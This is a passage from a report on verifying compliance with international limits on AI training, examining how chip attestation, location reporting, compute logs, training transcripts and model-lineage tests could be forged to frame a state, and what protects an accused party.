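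Researchers who design attestation for AI often set these problems aside. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for proving properties of large models, assumes that Nvidia's H100 hardware is trustworthy and excludes physical attacks. The parties to an agreement that adopted such a scheme would need to justify those assumptions separately.

Sakurai thinks waiting for more robust hardware is unrealistic, and compares several ways to add the missing information about who controls a machine. AMD can give a registered cloud company its own signing key, so that reports identify the company. Intel lets a machine's owner sign a certificate containing the machine's identity. Sakurai's own design, TEE Anchor, works similarly on processors from several makers, and added about five milliseconds to each check in tests on Intel machines.

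These schemes protect declared machines from impersonation by outsiders. They rely on the owner to keep the machines physically secure, and a state hiding a server would not certify it. The Proof of Cloud Alliance is closer to what rival states would need. Several independent organizations jointly keep a registry that matches chips to their locations. New entries need a majority vote and evidence that takes effort to gather, such as a visit by members. With such a registry, an accuser with a forged report would have to explain why the report contradicted a record that neither side controlled.

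### Chips that report their location

US officials want chips to report their location to help catch smugglers, and the same reports could become evidence under an AI agreement. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described an optional Nvidia feature that could indicate which country a chip was in. According to The Decoder, the feature relied on network delay rather than GPS.

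A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the time a reply takes sets a limit on the chip's distance:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply after 0.32 milliseconds means the chip is within 32 kilometers (about 20 miles). If the network adds one millisecond of delay, the limit grows by 100 kilometers. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET, a Georgetown University research center, put the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not Singapore from the data centers just across the Malaysian border in Johor, or a secret building from declared ones in the same city.

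Extra network delay makes a chip seem farther away, never closer, so someone who interferes with the network can't make an honest chip appear to be near an alleged secret site. They could, however, slow its replies until it no longer appeared to be in its declared building. Someone who stole the chip's key could fake its presence near the secret site by using the key to sign replies from a computer there. If the real chip also replied from its declared building within the same few minutes, the conflicting replies would reveal the forgery. Investigators should therefore ask for every reply the chip gave around that time, and should treat a missing reply as a reason to visit, not as proof that the chip has moved.

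Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the millions in use, and that Nvidia will continue its own visits to customers. The software estimates chips' locations from server telemetry and network delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia has given no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no details of how the company would enforce the rule.

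The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach the act to the annual defense bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill.

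The Act's text allowed for inspections, sworn company statements or signals from the chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The choice would matter in a dispute, because a sworn statement depends on the company's honesty, whereas a chip's signed reply with a measured delay gives others something to recheck.

The industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put that in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it.

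### Distrust of a rival's chip maker

The Chinese government already suspects that American chips could be used against their owners. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way to control a device or extract information from it. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and said in early August that they had no "kill switches" for disabling them remotely and that it should not be required to add them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

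China has published no technical proof of a backdoor in the H20, but its worry has some basis. US authorities reportedly hid trackers in some shipments of AI chips, though not in the chips' circuits (The Decoder, *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments*). China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. The Chip Security Act would only provide for locating chips, but Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a license before connecting.

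Beijing would have even more reason to object to relying on reports from Nvidia chips than on allied companies' production records, since an American company would have made the keys, issued the certificates and measured the delays. If Chinese data centers used Huawei chips, an American intelligence service would find it harder to forge the signatures, but Washington would have little reason to accept them as evidence that a site was complying.

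### Hardware vetted by both sides

Baker and colleagues propose moving the checking out of the AI chips and into network taps and power sensors that both sides have examined. All parties would use the same design, which should be open-source and as simple as possible, and they might develop it together. The inspected state would oversee manufacture, scan the devices for additions and take a random sample apart. It could also limit how much data the devices sent out. The inspectors would rely on tamper-evident enclosures and regular checks.

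Baker and colleagues also want precautions against espionage and sabotage by the inspectors. These would make framing harder, particularly if each record needed two signatures, with each side holding one key, because a forger would then have to obtain both keys. An accused state could also compare a disputed chip report with the separate device's record, which wouldn't depend on Nvidia or Huawei.

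Taking apart a random sample of devices is more likely to expose widespread tampering than a single altered device. If 100 of a site's 10,000 devices have been altered and inspectors take 300 apart, the chance that they find at least one altered device is about 95 percent. If only one has been altered, the chance is 3 percent. One altered device might be enough to start an accusation, so the agreement should require matching records from many devices before anyone concludes that a violation occurred.

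These devices are far from ready. Baker and colleagues write that suitable taps and sensors still need to be designed and manufactured, as do tamper-proof enclosures, and that a method is needed for checking that a finished circuit matches its published design. Taps that capture all the traffic between AI chips would require changing proprietary hardware. Close monitoring might take millions of devices, one for each data center chip.

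Dedicated security hardware also has a poor record. One expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken every hardware security module (a component built solely to protect keys) they had obtained.

The alternative is to build better security into the AI chips, which would take longer because it can't be retrofitted. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Simple power sensors look easier to start with, since they could be fitted to existing equipment. Using one sensor per server rack would require far fewer devices but widen the error margins.

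## Forged compute logs and training transcripts

Power readings and chip signatures can show that a hall's accelerators were running and which software they loaded. But an accuser needs a record of the computation itself, either a compute log or a training transcript, to show that a state trained a model past the limit.

Researchers have tried to fake such records, and to catch the fakes, in controlled experiments on models with about 1,600 to a billion weights, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion. The experiments are therefore good evidence of which kinds of fake get past which tests, but weak evidence of the error rates to expect on a frontier model. The rest of the literature consists of protocol designs that no state has used.

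### What the records contain

A compute log lists the chips that ran each job, its start and finish times, the account that ordered it and the program. An accuser can calculate a FLOP total from these entries. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, puts the speed of one H100 at 10^15 operations a second, or 8.64 × 10^19 a day. A job on 20,000 H100s for 90 days could account for up to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A forger who changed a job's duration from 9 days to 90 would increase its total tenfold.

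The change is easy to make, but other jobs were running on those chips during the extra 81 days, and the people who ordered those jobs have their own bills and results, which could contradict the forgery.

A training transcript records much more than a compute log. In Shavit's definition, it contains the run's settings (including the random seed that fixes the starting weights), the training data in the order it was used, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. Anyone with two neighboring checkpoints, the data between them and suitable hardware can repeat that stretch of training and compare the results, which a compute log alone does not allow.

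Transcripts are also very large. Shavit notes that a single checkpoint may take terabytes, so 10,000 checkpoints of 2 terabytes each would fill 20 petabytes. A leaker is unlikely to get that much data out of a building, so an accuser would more plausibly have a log, a settings file and a handful of checkpoints.

### How a commitment works

A commitment relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long. Changing one letter of the file changes the whole string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that produces the same string. A developer hashes its log or transcript, gives the string to the other side and keeps the file. The string reveals practically nothing about the file's contents. In a dispute, the developer hands over the file and the other side hashes it. If the strings match, the file has not changed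 since the developer gave them the string.

Suppose a state lodges the hash of its February compute log on 1 March. In July an accuser publishes a "leaked" February log with an extra job. The leaked log has a different hash, so it can't be the log the state hashed.

The state could still have lodged a false log in March. A commitment makes later changes to a record detectable but doesn't ensure that the record was true to begin with, so designers pair commitments with re-execution.

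### Re-running a random sample

Repeating a whole training run would take as much compute as the original, so a verifier picks segments of the transcript at random, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, repeats the recorded steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two seldom match exactly because GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then gives slightly different sums. The verifier therefore accepts any difference within a set tolerance.

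If a fraction f of the segments is false, a randomly chosen segment is genuine with probability 1 − f, and k of them are all genuine with probability (1 − f)^k. So:

chance of a catch = 1 − (1 − f)^k

| Segments re-run (k) | Chance of a catch if 5% are false | Chance that a fully honest transcript fails at least once, if 1% of genuine segments fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 60 | 95% | 45% |
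| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The last column uses the same formula with an invented failure rate. The more segments a verifier checks, the more likely an innocent state is to fail one, so the verifier should rerun a failed segment before anyone makes an accusation. Rerunning it helps if the failure was a random glitch, but not if the verifier's chips always give a slightly different answer from the developer's.

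Checking a sample of a large training run still takes a lot of compute. Re-running 60 of 10,000 segments takes 0.6 percent of the original computation. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, that is 6 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than Shavit lists for the entire training of Chinchilla, a model DeepMind published in 2022. At full theoretical speed, 1,000 H100s would need a week to do that much computation.

The formula also depends on every false segment failing its re-run. If only half fail, 60 re-runs catch the forgery 78 percent of the time. Small forgeries are much harder to find. If one segment in a thousand is false, 100 re-runs have a 10 percent chance of including a false one, and a verifier would need about 3,000 to reach 95 percent.

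The verifier has to choose which segments of the transcript to re-run. If the accuser picks five segments and all five re-run correctly, investigators have learned nothing about the rest of the alleged run.

### Fakes and tests, 2021 to 2024

Research on faked transcripts began with the commercial problem of proving that a developer had trained a model and had not stolen it. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed that the developer keep a record of the training and that a verifier re-run parts of it. They argued that a thief with the finished weights would need at least as much computation to fake the record as to train the model honestly.

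The argument held for about a year, until Fang, Jia and colleagues, a team that included several of the original researchers, published *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). They made fakes for two image classifiers, ResNet-20, with about 270,000 weights, and the much larger ResNet-50. Their verifier allowed an error of up to 0.8 percent of the distance that normally separates two independently trained copies of the same model. The fakes stayed well inside that limit even when the verifier re-ran every segment.

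The fakes also took very little compute. Each fake checkpoint took the equivalent of less than one forward pass (one batch of data going through the model once), while honest training takes about 30 per checkpoint if the developer saves one every ten steps.

The weak point was the fixed tolerance. When Fang and colleagues scaled the tolerance to the size of each change in the weights, the check caught every fake known at the time, though they couldn't prove it would catch new ones. Jia and colleagues had also suggested re-running only the largest changes to save effort. When only the five largest in each pass through the data were re-run, the fakes passed every time, because a forger who knows the selection rule also knows which segments have to be sound.

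Shavit applied the idea to arms control, where a forger has more money and information. A state hiding a prohibited run has the true transcript and might be willing to spend twice the cost of the run on a convincing fake. Shavit defined the problem of verifying training transcripts from such a state, but did not solve it.

Two of the suggestions are still relevant to forged logs and transcripts. The first is for developers to lodge a hash of their settings and data before training starts, when nobody can yet know how the weights will turn out. The second is for each chip's firmware to save a hash of the weights in its memory at random times, so that inspectors could take a chip from a rack and check which run it had worked on.

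Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tested checks on language models that take less compute. They mainly used a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens (word fragments), saving 18 checkpoints. They found that a model does noticeably better on text it has just seen than on comparable text it hasn't, and that this advantage then fades. A verifier can therefore check whether the model had just been trained on the data that the transcript lists for each checkpoint. Testing 1 percent of the data was enough, and the new checks together took about 1.3 percent of the compute used in the original training. The effect was clearer in larger models, up to the largest they tested, which had a billion weights.

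Choi and colleagues also tied the starting weights and the order of the data to a hash of the dataset. Changing a single item would then change both, so a forger could no longer pick data to steer the weights toward a chosen result. This rule doesn't work for reinforcement learning, which developers of frontier models now use a lot, because the model generates its own training data as it goes. The checks that take little compute also can't detect data that a developer used and left out of the transcript. Re-running a segment can, but a modest addition in a few segments would probably escape detection.

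By then other researchers were claiming that a developer could swap the data in a genuine transcript afterwards and still pass a re-run. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, compared the errors from such swaps with the ordinary noise of honest re-runs, on four models with 1,601 to 5.7 million weights. When the forger replaced a whole batch of data, the error was at least 10,000 times the noise in two of the three number formats tested, and about 100 times the noise in bfloat16, a low-precision format common in large training runs. A verifier who had measured the normal noise would detect the swap in all three formats.

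Smaller swaps did better. With one example in a hundred replaced, in bfloat16, the error was sometimes no bigger than the noise.

The same experiments show how an honest developer could fail verification. A verifier might re-run a small model on its own RTX 4090 graphics cards, see errors of about 10^-8, and make that the limit. But if the developer had used an older Tesla V100, the errors could be much larger. Suliman and colleagues measured errors of up to 10^-6 between those two cards, a hundred times the limit. A verifier using Nvidia chips to check a Chinese run on Huawei chips could have this problem with every segment.

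### Designs from 2025 and 2026

The most detailed recent proposal is Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It is designed for rivals who won't trust each other's chips at all. Network taps on the cables leaving each group of servers would hash all passing traffic. A passive splitter in the optical fiber would send each hash to both sides, and the host would recompute it from its own copy of the traffic.

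The host's check is meant to stop the tap from leaking secrets. It would also protect an innocent host from a tap that submitted false hashes, because the host would notice the first one that didn't match.

Later the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the host feeds the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside its data center. The set includes at least three computers of different makes, one trusted by the host, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each repeats the work and checks it, and no result leaves unless they agree. The chips that do the heavy arithmetic don't receive the expected answer, so a compromised chip can't simply return it.

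Cankaya separates three ways for a check to go wrong. If the host can't produce data that matches a hash, the host has failed the check. If the data match but the re-run gives a different result, the host may have described the work falsely, or something may have broken. If the three computers disagree with one another, that also needs investigating. Cankaya considers the form of the investigation a partly political question and leaves it open. But Cankaya warns, citing the intelligence failures over Iraq's weapons, that the agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every bug as a violation.

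Any state worried about being framed should want that procedure settled before it signs. The design also suits inference better than training, because a training run produces so much internal traffic that the taps would probably have to sample it.

Cankaya also describes Verde, a method published in 2025 for making re-runs agree exactly. Verde fixes the order of the arithmetic, and in tests on language models it gave bit-for-bit identical answers on several kinds of Nvidia GPU. Exact agreement would remove the error tolerance that a forger could exploit, and no honest transcript would fail because of rounding. The tests covered inference, and extending the result to other chip makers' hardware would take more work.

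### Which barrier would stop someone framing a state

These schemes are also meant to catch a state that understates its own computing. Someone framing a state has to produce a transcript that re-runs correctly and matches any records the accused state submitted earlier.

Re-running correctly is a surprisingly weak test of a training transcript. The question in the 2021 and 2022 papers was whether a transcript could be faked with less computation than real training, but a government with large AI developers of its own doesn't need to save computation. It can obtain genuine transcripts and falsify the owner and location. These will still re-run perfectly because somebody really did the computation, and the weights don't identify a country. Re-execution can expose a forger who never had access to a large run, such as a small faction or a private swindler, but it is close to useless against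 a major power.

The accused state's commitments are a much harder obstacle. To get around one, the forger would have to produce a second file with the same hash, which is computationally infeasible, or lodge a false hash in the accused state's name before making the accusation, which would require an insider or a stolen signing key. Commitments also cover the gap that Suliman and colleagues found. A re-run might not detect one forbidden document added to the record of a lawful run, but the dataset's hash would no longer match the commitment.

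That protection covers only work the state has declared. An accuser will usually allege a separate, secret run and argue that a cheating state would not have lodged a hash for it. The state's best reply is compute accounting, which can show that its chips were doing other work.

Suppose the accused state has 100,000 H100s, and its committed records, checked by sampling, account for 97 percent of the chips' time over 90 days. The remaining 3 percent is 270,000 chip-days, or at most 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is too little for the 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example but enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP, so the state would have to answer an accusation of the smaller run some other way.

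Shavit's chip snapshots would help more, but they are still only a proposal. If the accuser claims that the secret run used a fifth of those 100,000 chips for all 90 days, each chip in the run should hold about nine snapshots, at Shavit's assumed rate of one every ten days. If that claim were true, a random sample of 50 chips would include none from the run only about once in 70,000 tries, so finding no trace in the sample would be strong evidence for the state. Shavit doubts that many of the chips already sold could be adapted, and snapshots wouldn't help the state rebut a claim that it has other chips it never declared.

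Commitments create a new danger for an innocent state, because once it has lodged a hash, it must be able to produce the file. Under Cankaya's rules, a missing or damaged file is a failed challenge. Shavit would require a transcript for every run that a sampled chip worked on, including small ones, since a single snapshot doesn't reveal the size of the run. A saboteur could therefore make the state fail a challenge by destroying a file, without forging anything. States can reduce the risk by keeping copies in several places and hashing records in small pieces, so that one damaged disk spoils only one piece. Investigators who find a file missing should ask who had access to the storage before they call it concealment.

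### When nobody has lodged a commitment

Investigators would probably have to settle an early accusation without any commitments. The accused state could produce its own logs, but the accuser would say that the state had rewritten them.

Investigators would still have the transcript, which may reveal the hardware that produced it. When Suliman and colleagues forced their software to do the arithmetic in a fixed order, a re-run on the same model of GPU gave zero error, and a re-run on a different model never did. If an accuser attributes a transcript to Huawei chips and it re-runs with zero error on Nvidia's, someone almost certainly produced it on Nvidia's. They tried this on only one tiny AI model and two Nvidia cards, so it needs testing at scale before anyone relies on it. Methods like Verde, which make results identical across different chips, would also remove this clue, at least among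 the chips they cover.

The weights may also identify their real owner. Fang and colleagues trained the same design on the same data many times, changing only the random choices, and the finished models ended up about as far from one another as if they had nothing in common. So if a checkpoint in the accuser's file nearly coincides with one that another developer holds, somebody copied it. That comparison needs the other developer's cooperation, which may be hard to get if its own government made the accusation. (A finished model that turns up without any transcript raises separate problems.)

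The training data can also contain anachronisms like those that exposed the Niger letters as forgeries. For example, a run that supposedly ended in March can't have used a web page that first appeared in May. There seems to be no published test of how often forged transcripts would contain such errors, and a forger who relabeled a genuine run from the right months would avoid them.

Commitments can still be useful after an accusation if both sides make them at once. The accuser should lodge a hash of its complete evidence before it sees any reply, so that it can't quietly correct a date or a chip count after the accused points out the error. The accused should lodge hashes of all its logs and checkpoints the same day. The hashes would stop either side from quietly changing its evidence during the investigation, though they can't prove that the accused's records were honest beforehand.

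## Planted model weights

An accuser's only evidence may be a finished model, with no log or transcript. State A might say that its agents copied a file of weights from a server in state B, or inspectors might find the file there themselves. Having the file doesn't mean that B trained the model, because copying a model takes hours and training one takes months. The file still seems more solid than an invoice or a photograph, because anyone with enough chips can load it and watch the model answer questions.

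Most research on tracing weights consists of controlled experiments, in which researchers compare pairs of models with known histories and check whether a score separates related models from unrelated ones. Most of the models are public and have fewer than 15 billion weights. The experiments are good evidence of which kinds of ancestry leave a trace, but error rates could differ for a model large enough to break a cap. A 2025 public dispute over a Huawei model is an example of parties disagreeing about such a comparison.

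### Four claims in one accusation

The accuser claims that the weights exist, that producing them required a prohibited training run, that the accused state carried out the run, and that it did so after the rules took effect.

Investigators can easily check that the weights exist if the accuser hands over the file. Remote access or saved conversations are much weaker evidence, because a different model could be producing the answers. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which presents a tool for tracing models, describes a related problem. A model called Reflection-70B was marketed as a breakthrough in 2024 until outsiders compared its weights with those of known models and found that the claims didn't hold up. Investigators should therefore insist on the file and record its hash at once, so that any later swap can be detected.

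Whether the weights took a prohibited run to produce is much harder to establish. For a simple language model that uses all its weights on every token, a common approximation is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Investigators can count the weights, but the file doesn't record how many tokens the model was trained on. A model with 400 billion weights would have taken about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP if its developer used 4 trillion tokens, and ten times as much with 40 trillion. Under a cap of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, only the first run would be lawful.

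Investigators can also misjudge how much computation was used to train a model if they rely on its number of weights. A developer can enlarge a trained model by repeating some of its layers, or by "upcycling" it into a mixture of experts, a design in which only some of the weights process each token. Investigators therefore have to test what the model can do and compare it with models whose training computation they know. The accuracy of that comparison depends on how well they know the efficiency of current training methods.

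Model weights contain no record of the country that trained them. A preference for the Chinese language or a refusal to discuss certain political topics is weak evidence, since a short period of extra training can add either. Investigators can sometimes link the weights to a known model from the accused state, but if that model is public, anyone could have built on it. American companies build on Chinese models. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) counted 22 of Nvidia's Nemotron models that are documented as built from the weights of Qwen, Alibaba's family of public models. A link to an unpublished model would be much stronger evidence, because only its developer, someone the developer trusted or a thief could have used it.

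The date of the run is also uncertain. Anyone can change the date on a file. If the model correctly describes events from May, someone was still training it in or after May, but a brief update could have added that knowledge to a much older model. A model that lacks knowledge of recent events isn't necessarily old either, because a developer can train a new model on old data. The best evidence of a model's age is a record that a neutral body received a hash of its weights before the agreement began.

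### Comparing the weights

A lineage test is a statistical test of whether one model was derived from another. The most direct tests compare the models' weights. Simple comparisons work when someone has only fine-tuned a model (trained it a little further for a particular purpose), but they can fail if someone has rearranged its internal parts without changing its answers.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, designed a score that survives some of these rearrangements. A language model consists of a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the data passing through. Thakur and Khoury multiply the matrices at the two ends of a block to get a single square matrix M. In trained models M tends to have a strong diagonal, whatever their ancestry, so they subtract its average:

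R = M − (tr(M) ÷ d) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries of M, d is the width of the matrix and I is the identity matrix. They then measure how closely R in one model matches R in the other and average the results over all blocks. A score near 1 indicates shared ancestry, while unrelated models score near 0.

One study compared Meta's LLaMA-2 with three known descendants and seven unrelated models of the same shape. Two descendants had similarity scores above 0.99. The third, CodeLlama, which Meta had trained much further on computer code, scored 0.336, while no unrelated model scored above 0.0004. Shuffling the units inside the blocks left the score unchanged but removed more than 93 percent of the signal in an ordinary comparison of weights. The method needs both models' weights and works only if their depth and width match.

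Bin Adil and Aamir instead read a sample of each model, about 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that might take up 15 gigabytes. They combine four kinds of measurement into a probability that one model descends from the other. They report a match only at 0.90 or above, a high threshold they chose because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed match. The lowest probability for a true descendant was 0.943, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.660. Zeng (2026), in *AWM*, also reported perfect results from comparing weights, on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs.

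### Comparing answers and training data

If investigators can query a model but can't get its weights, they have to rely on its answers. This could happen if the accused state had a public chatbot and the accuser claimed that it came from the planted file.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) describes a test of a model's origin based on the order in which the model saw its training data. Developers normally shuffle the data, and a model remembers late items slightly better than early ones. A tester measures how probable the suspect model finds each item and checks whether the probabilities rise with the items' positions in the original run. An unrelated model's probabilities don't depend on that shuffled order, so the tester can calculate exactly how likely a given match would be by chance.

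The researchers tested their method on over 40 fine-tuned versions of public models with 1 to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the chance of an unrelated model matching so well was at most one in 100 million. Among the models from the public Pythia family, the three weakest matches came from models that had become much worse at predicting text. The method also showed that a widely used Pythia model was almost certainly trained on a different version of its dataset than its documentation stated.

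The tester needs the original model's training data in the order it was used, which few developers publish. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose only part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. In a dispute between states, the order would also have to be genuine. An accuser could query the suspect model and then choose an order to match its outputs, so investigators should accept only an order whose hash a neutral body received before the suspect model existed.

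*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for identifying a model's likely ancestors without training data. The method compares the suspect model's answers with those of many candidate ancestors, removes the closest candidate if it is significantly closer than the rest, and repeats until no candidate stands out. The removed models form the list of likely ancestors. In tests with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list contained both in 96 percent of cases and averaged 2.1 models.

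Qiu and colleagues offer their method partly as a defense against false accusations of copying. Their guarantee limits the chance that the method's list of possible ancestors leaves out a true one, so it helps an accused developer when the accuser's model is not on the list. It offers less protection when the list wrongly includes an unrelated model.

| Study | What the tester needs | Size of test | Related models detected | Unrelated models wrongly flagged |
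|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur and Khoury | Both models' weights | 10 models compared with LLaMA-2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 7 |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Samples of both models' weights | 120 pairs | 13 of 13 | 0 of 107 |
| Zeng | Both models' weights | 150 pairs | 60 of 60 | 0 of 90 |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | The suspect's answers, and the original's training data in order | Over 40 fine-tuned models | All but 6 at one in 100 million | Tester sets the rate |
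| Qiu and colleagues | Answers from the suspect and the candidates | 455 models in total | Both ancestors listed in 96% of cases | Average list of 2.1 models when 2 were correct |

An earlier test that compares only answers also did well in *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which ran it on 160 related and 2,400 unrelated pairs. The test had 99.32 percent precision and 91.25 percent recall, which works out to 146 correct matches and one false match.

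### How much a match or a miss would prove

The table shows no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models, but even if those comparisons were independent, the true false-positive rate could be almost 3 percent. They weren't fully independent, because the same few base models appear repeatedly. With only seven unrelated models, the true rate could be as high as 35 percent. Thakur and Khoury acknowledge that they had few independent models for setting thresholds.

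Investigators who don't know where a file came from will compare it with many candidates, which increases the risk of a false match. Bin Adil and Aamir's database holds 37 base models. If each comparison had a 1 percent false-positive rate and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be about 31 percent. Investigators should therefore confirm a match with a second method that uses different evidence.

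Similar answers from two models are especially weak evidence that one descends from the other if nobody has calibrated the comparison. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its real descendant. Cisco reported comparing the behavior of 1,159 models, including 46 Nemotron models, some of which descend from Qwen. Qwen models made up 21.7 percent of the Nemotron models' closest neighbors and 14.9 percent of the whole catalog. That difference is much too small to identify the parent of a single file.

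Finding no match doesn't show that a model is original. SOLAR-10.7B has 48 layers but comes from a 32-layer model, and Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reported no match because it can't yet compare models of different depths. The true ancestor may also be missing from the database, especially if its developer never released it.

Most of these scores are the same whichever model comes first, so they can't show which one is the parent. Li and colleagues address this by adding a third related model. The directions from a parent to two separately fine-tuned children are almost unrelated, while the directions from one child to the parent and to the other child are partly the same. If the two fine-tunings changed the weights by equal amounts at right angles, the cosine of the angle between the directions would be 0 at the parent and about 0.71 at the child. Li and colleagues choose the model with the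 lower value as the parent. Their choices matched developers' public descriptions for 95.3 percent of parent-child pairs among 176 models in 16 families.

Whether a match between the planted file and B's public model helps the accuser could depend on which descends from the other. If the planted file descends from B's public model, anybody could have made it. If B's public model descends from the planted file, B's developer probably had the file first, which is strong evidence against B. But a test of descent shows only the order, not the dates, so B could still have trained the file's contents before the agreement.

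### Ownership tests that a dishonest accuser can rig

The closest research to framing comes from disputes over stolen models. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies methods for proving that a suspect model came from the accuser's model. Typically, the accuser submits inputs and the unusual answers its own model gives. A judge runs the same inputs through the suspect model and, if enough answers match, concludes that it is a copy.

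Liu and colleagues found that a dishonest accuser could submit inputs that mislead most models trained for the same task. An innocent model then gives the same wrong answers as the accuser's model and appears to be a copy of it. Researchers had previously worried mainly about thieves who disguise a stolen model.

"False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution" surveyed 16 methods for showing that a model was stolen, all of which are vulnerable in principle to false claims, and tested five. False claims succeeded against all five on image classifiers, including the commercial one behind Amazon's Rekognition service. The accuser needed training data similar to the suspect's but no access to the suspect model beforehand.

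Liu and colleagues found that false claims succeeded even when the accuser had to lodge a timestamped record of its claim before the suspect model existed. The record was accurate, but the accuser had chosen inputs that would have implicated almost any model.

In a dispute over prohibited training, A might hold the weights of a large model and claim that B's public chatbot descends from it. If the judge let A choose the test questions, A could make unrelated models look related. Liu and colleagues tested image classifiers, so their success rate doesn't carry over directly to language models, but letting the accuser choose the questions is a danger there too.

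Judges in such schemes set the passing score in advance, using inputs they generated honestly. That score doesn't show how unrelated models respond to the accuser's inputs. A sensible precaution would be to run the accuser's inputs on several models known to be unrelated. If those models also match, a match on these inputs is not evidence that two models are related.

Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed in *FIT-Print* that false claims also work against a second group of methods, which measure how similarly two models respond. In one test on images of dogs, the attack reduced the average distance between unrelated models from 0.131 to 0.093, below the 0.108 average for genuine copies.

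Their defense requires the accuser to fix a particular signature in advance. The suspect's responses must then reproduce that signature, so resembling the accuser's responses is no longer enough. In their own tests, the method blocked every false claim, flagged no unrelated models and still identified the real copies. A test by an outside group with an incentive to break the defense would be tougher.

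Investigators who have both models' weights can compare them directly, so the accuser cannot influence the result by choosing the questions. They should still set the comparison method and its threshold before seeing the files.

### The Pangu dispute

On 30 June 2025 Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights that it said it had trained on its own Ascend chips. On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub claiming that Huawei had built the model from Qwen-2.5 14B, made by its Chinese competitor Alibaba. TMTPost reported that the unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. A version of the paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), lists six names, but the paper is commonly described as the work of an anonymous group.

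Each layer of a language model contains four matrices that control attention, the process by which the model relates words to one another. Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the numbers in each matrix, a measure of how spread out they are. This gave four curves for each model, running from the first layer to the last. They rescaled the curves to remove differences in overall size and calculated the correlation between the two models' curves.

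The correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The comparison also showed that known descendants kept curves like their parents', including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had made from one of its own smaller models.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July, saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*). The lab acknowledged using some open-source code from other language models, and said it had followed the licenses and marked the code (Zhang, 2025, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). Shared code could explain a similar design, but it wouldn't by itself transfer one model's weights to another.

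The analysis then disappeared from GitHub, though the Wayback Machine kept a copy, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. The removal from GitHub could reflect pressure, a loss of confidence or a wish to stay anonymous, so it isn't evidence for either side.

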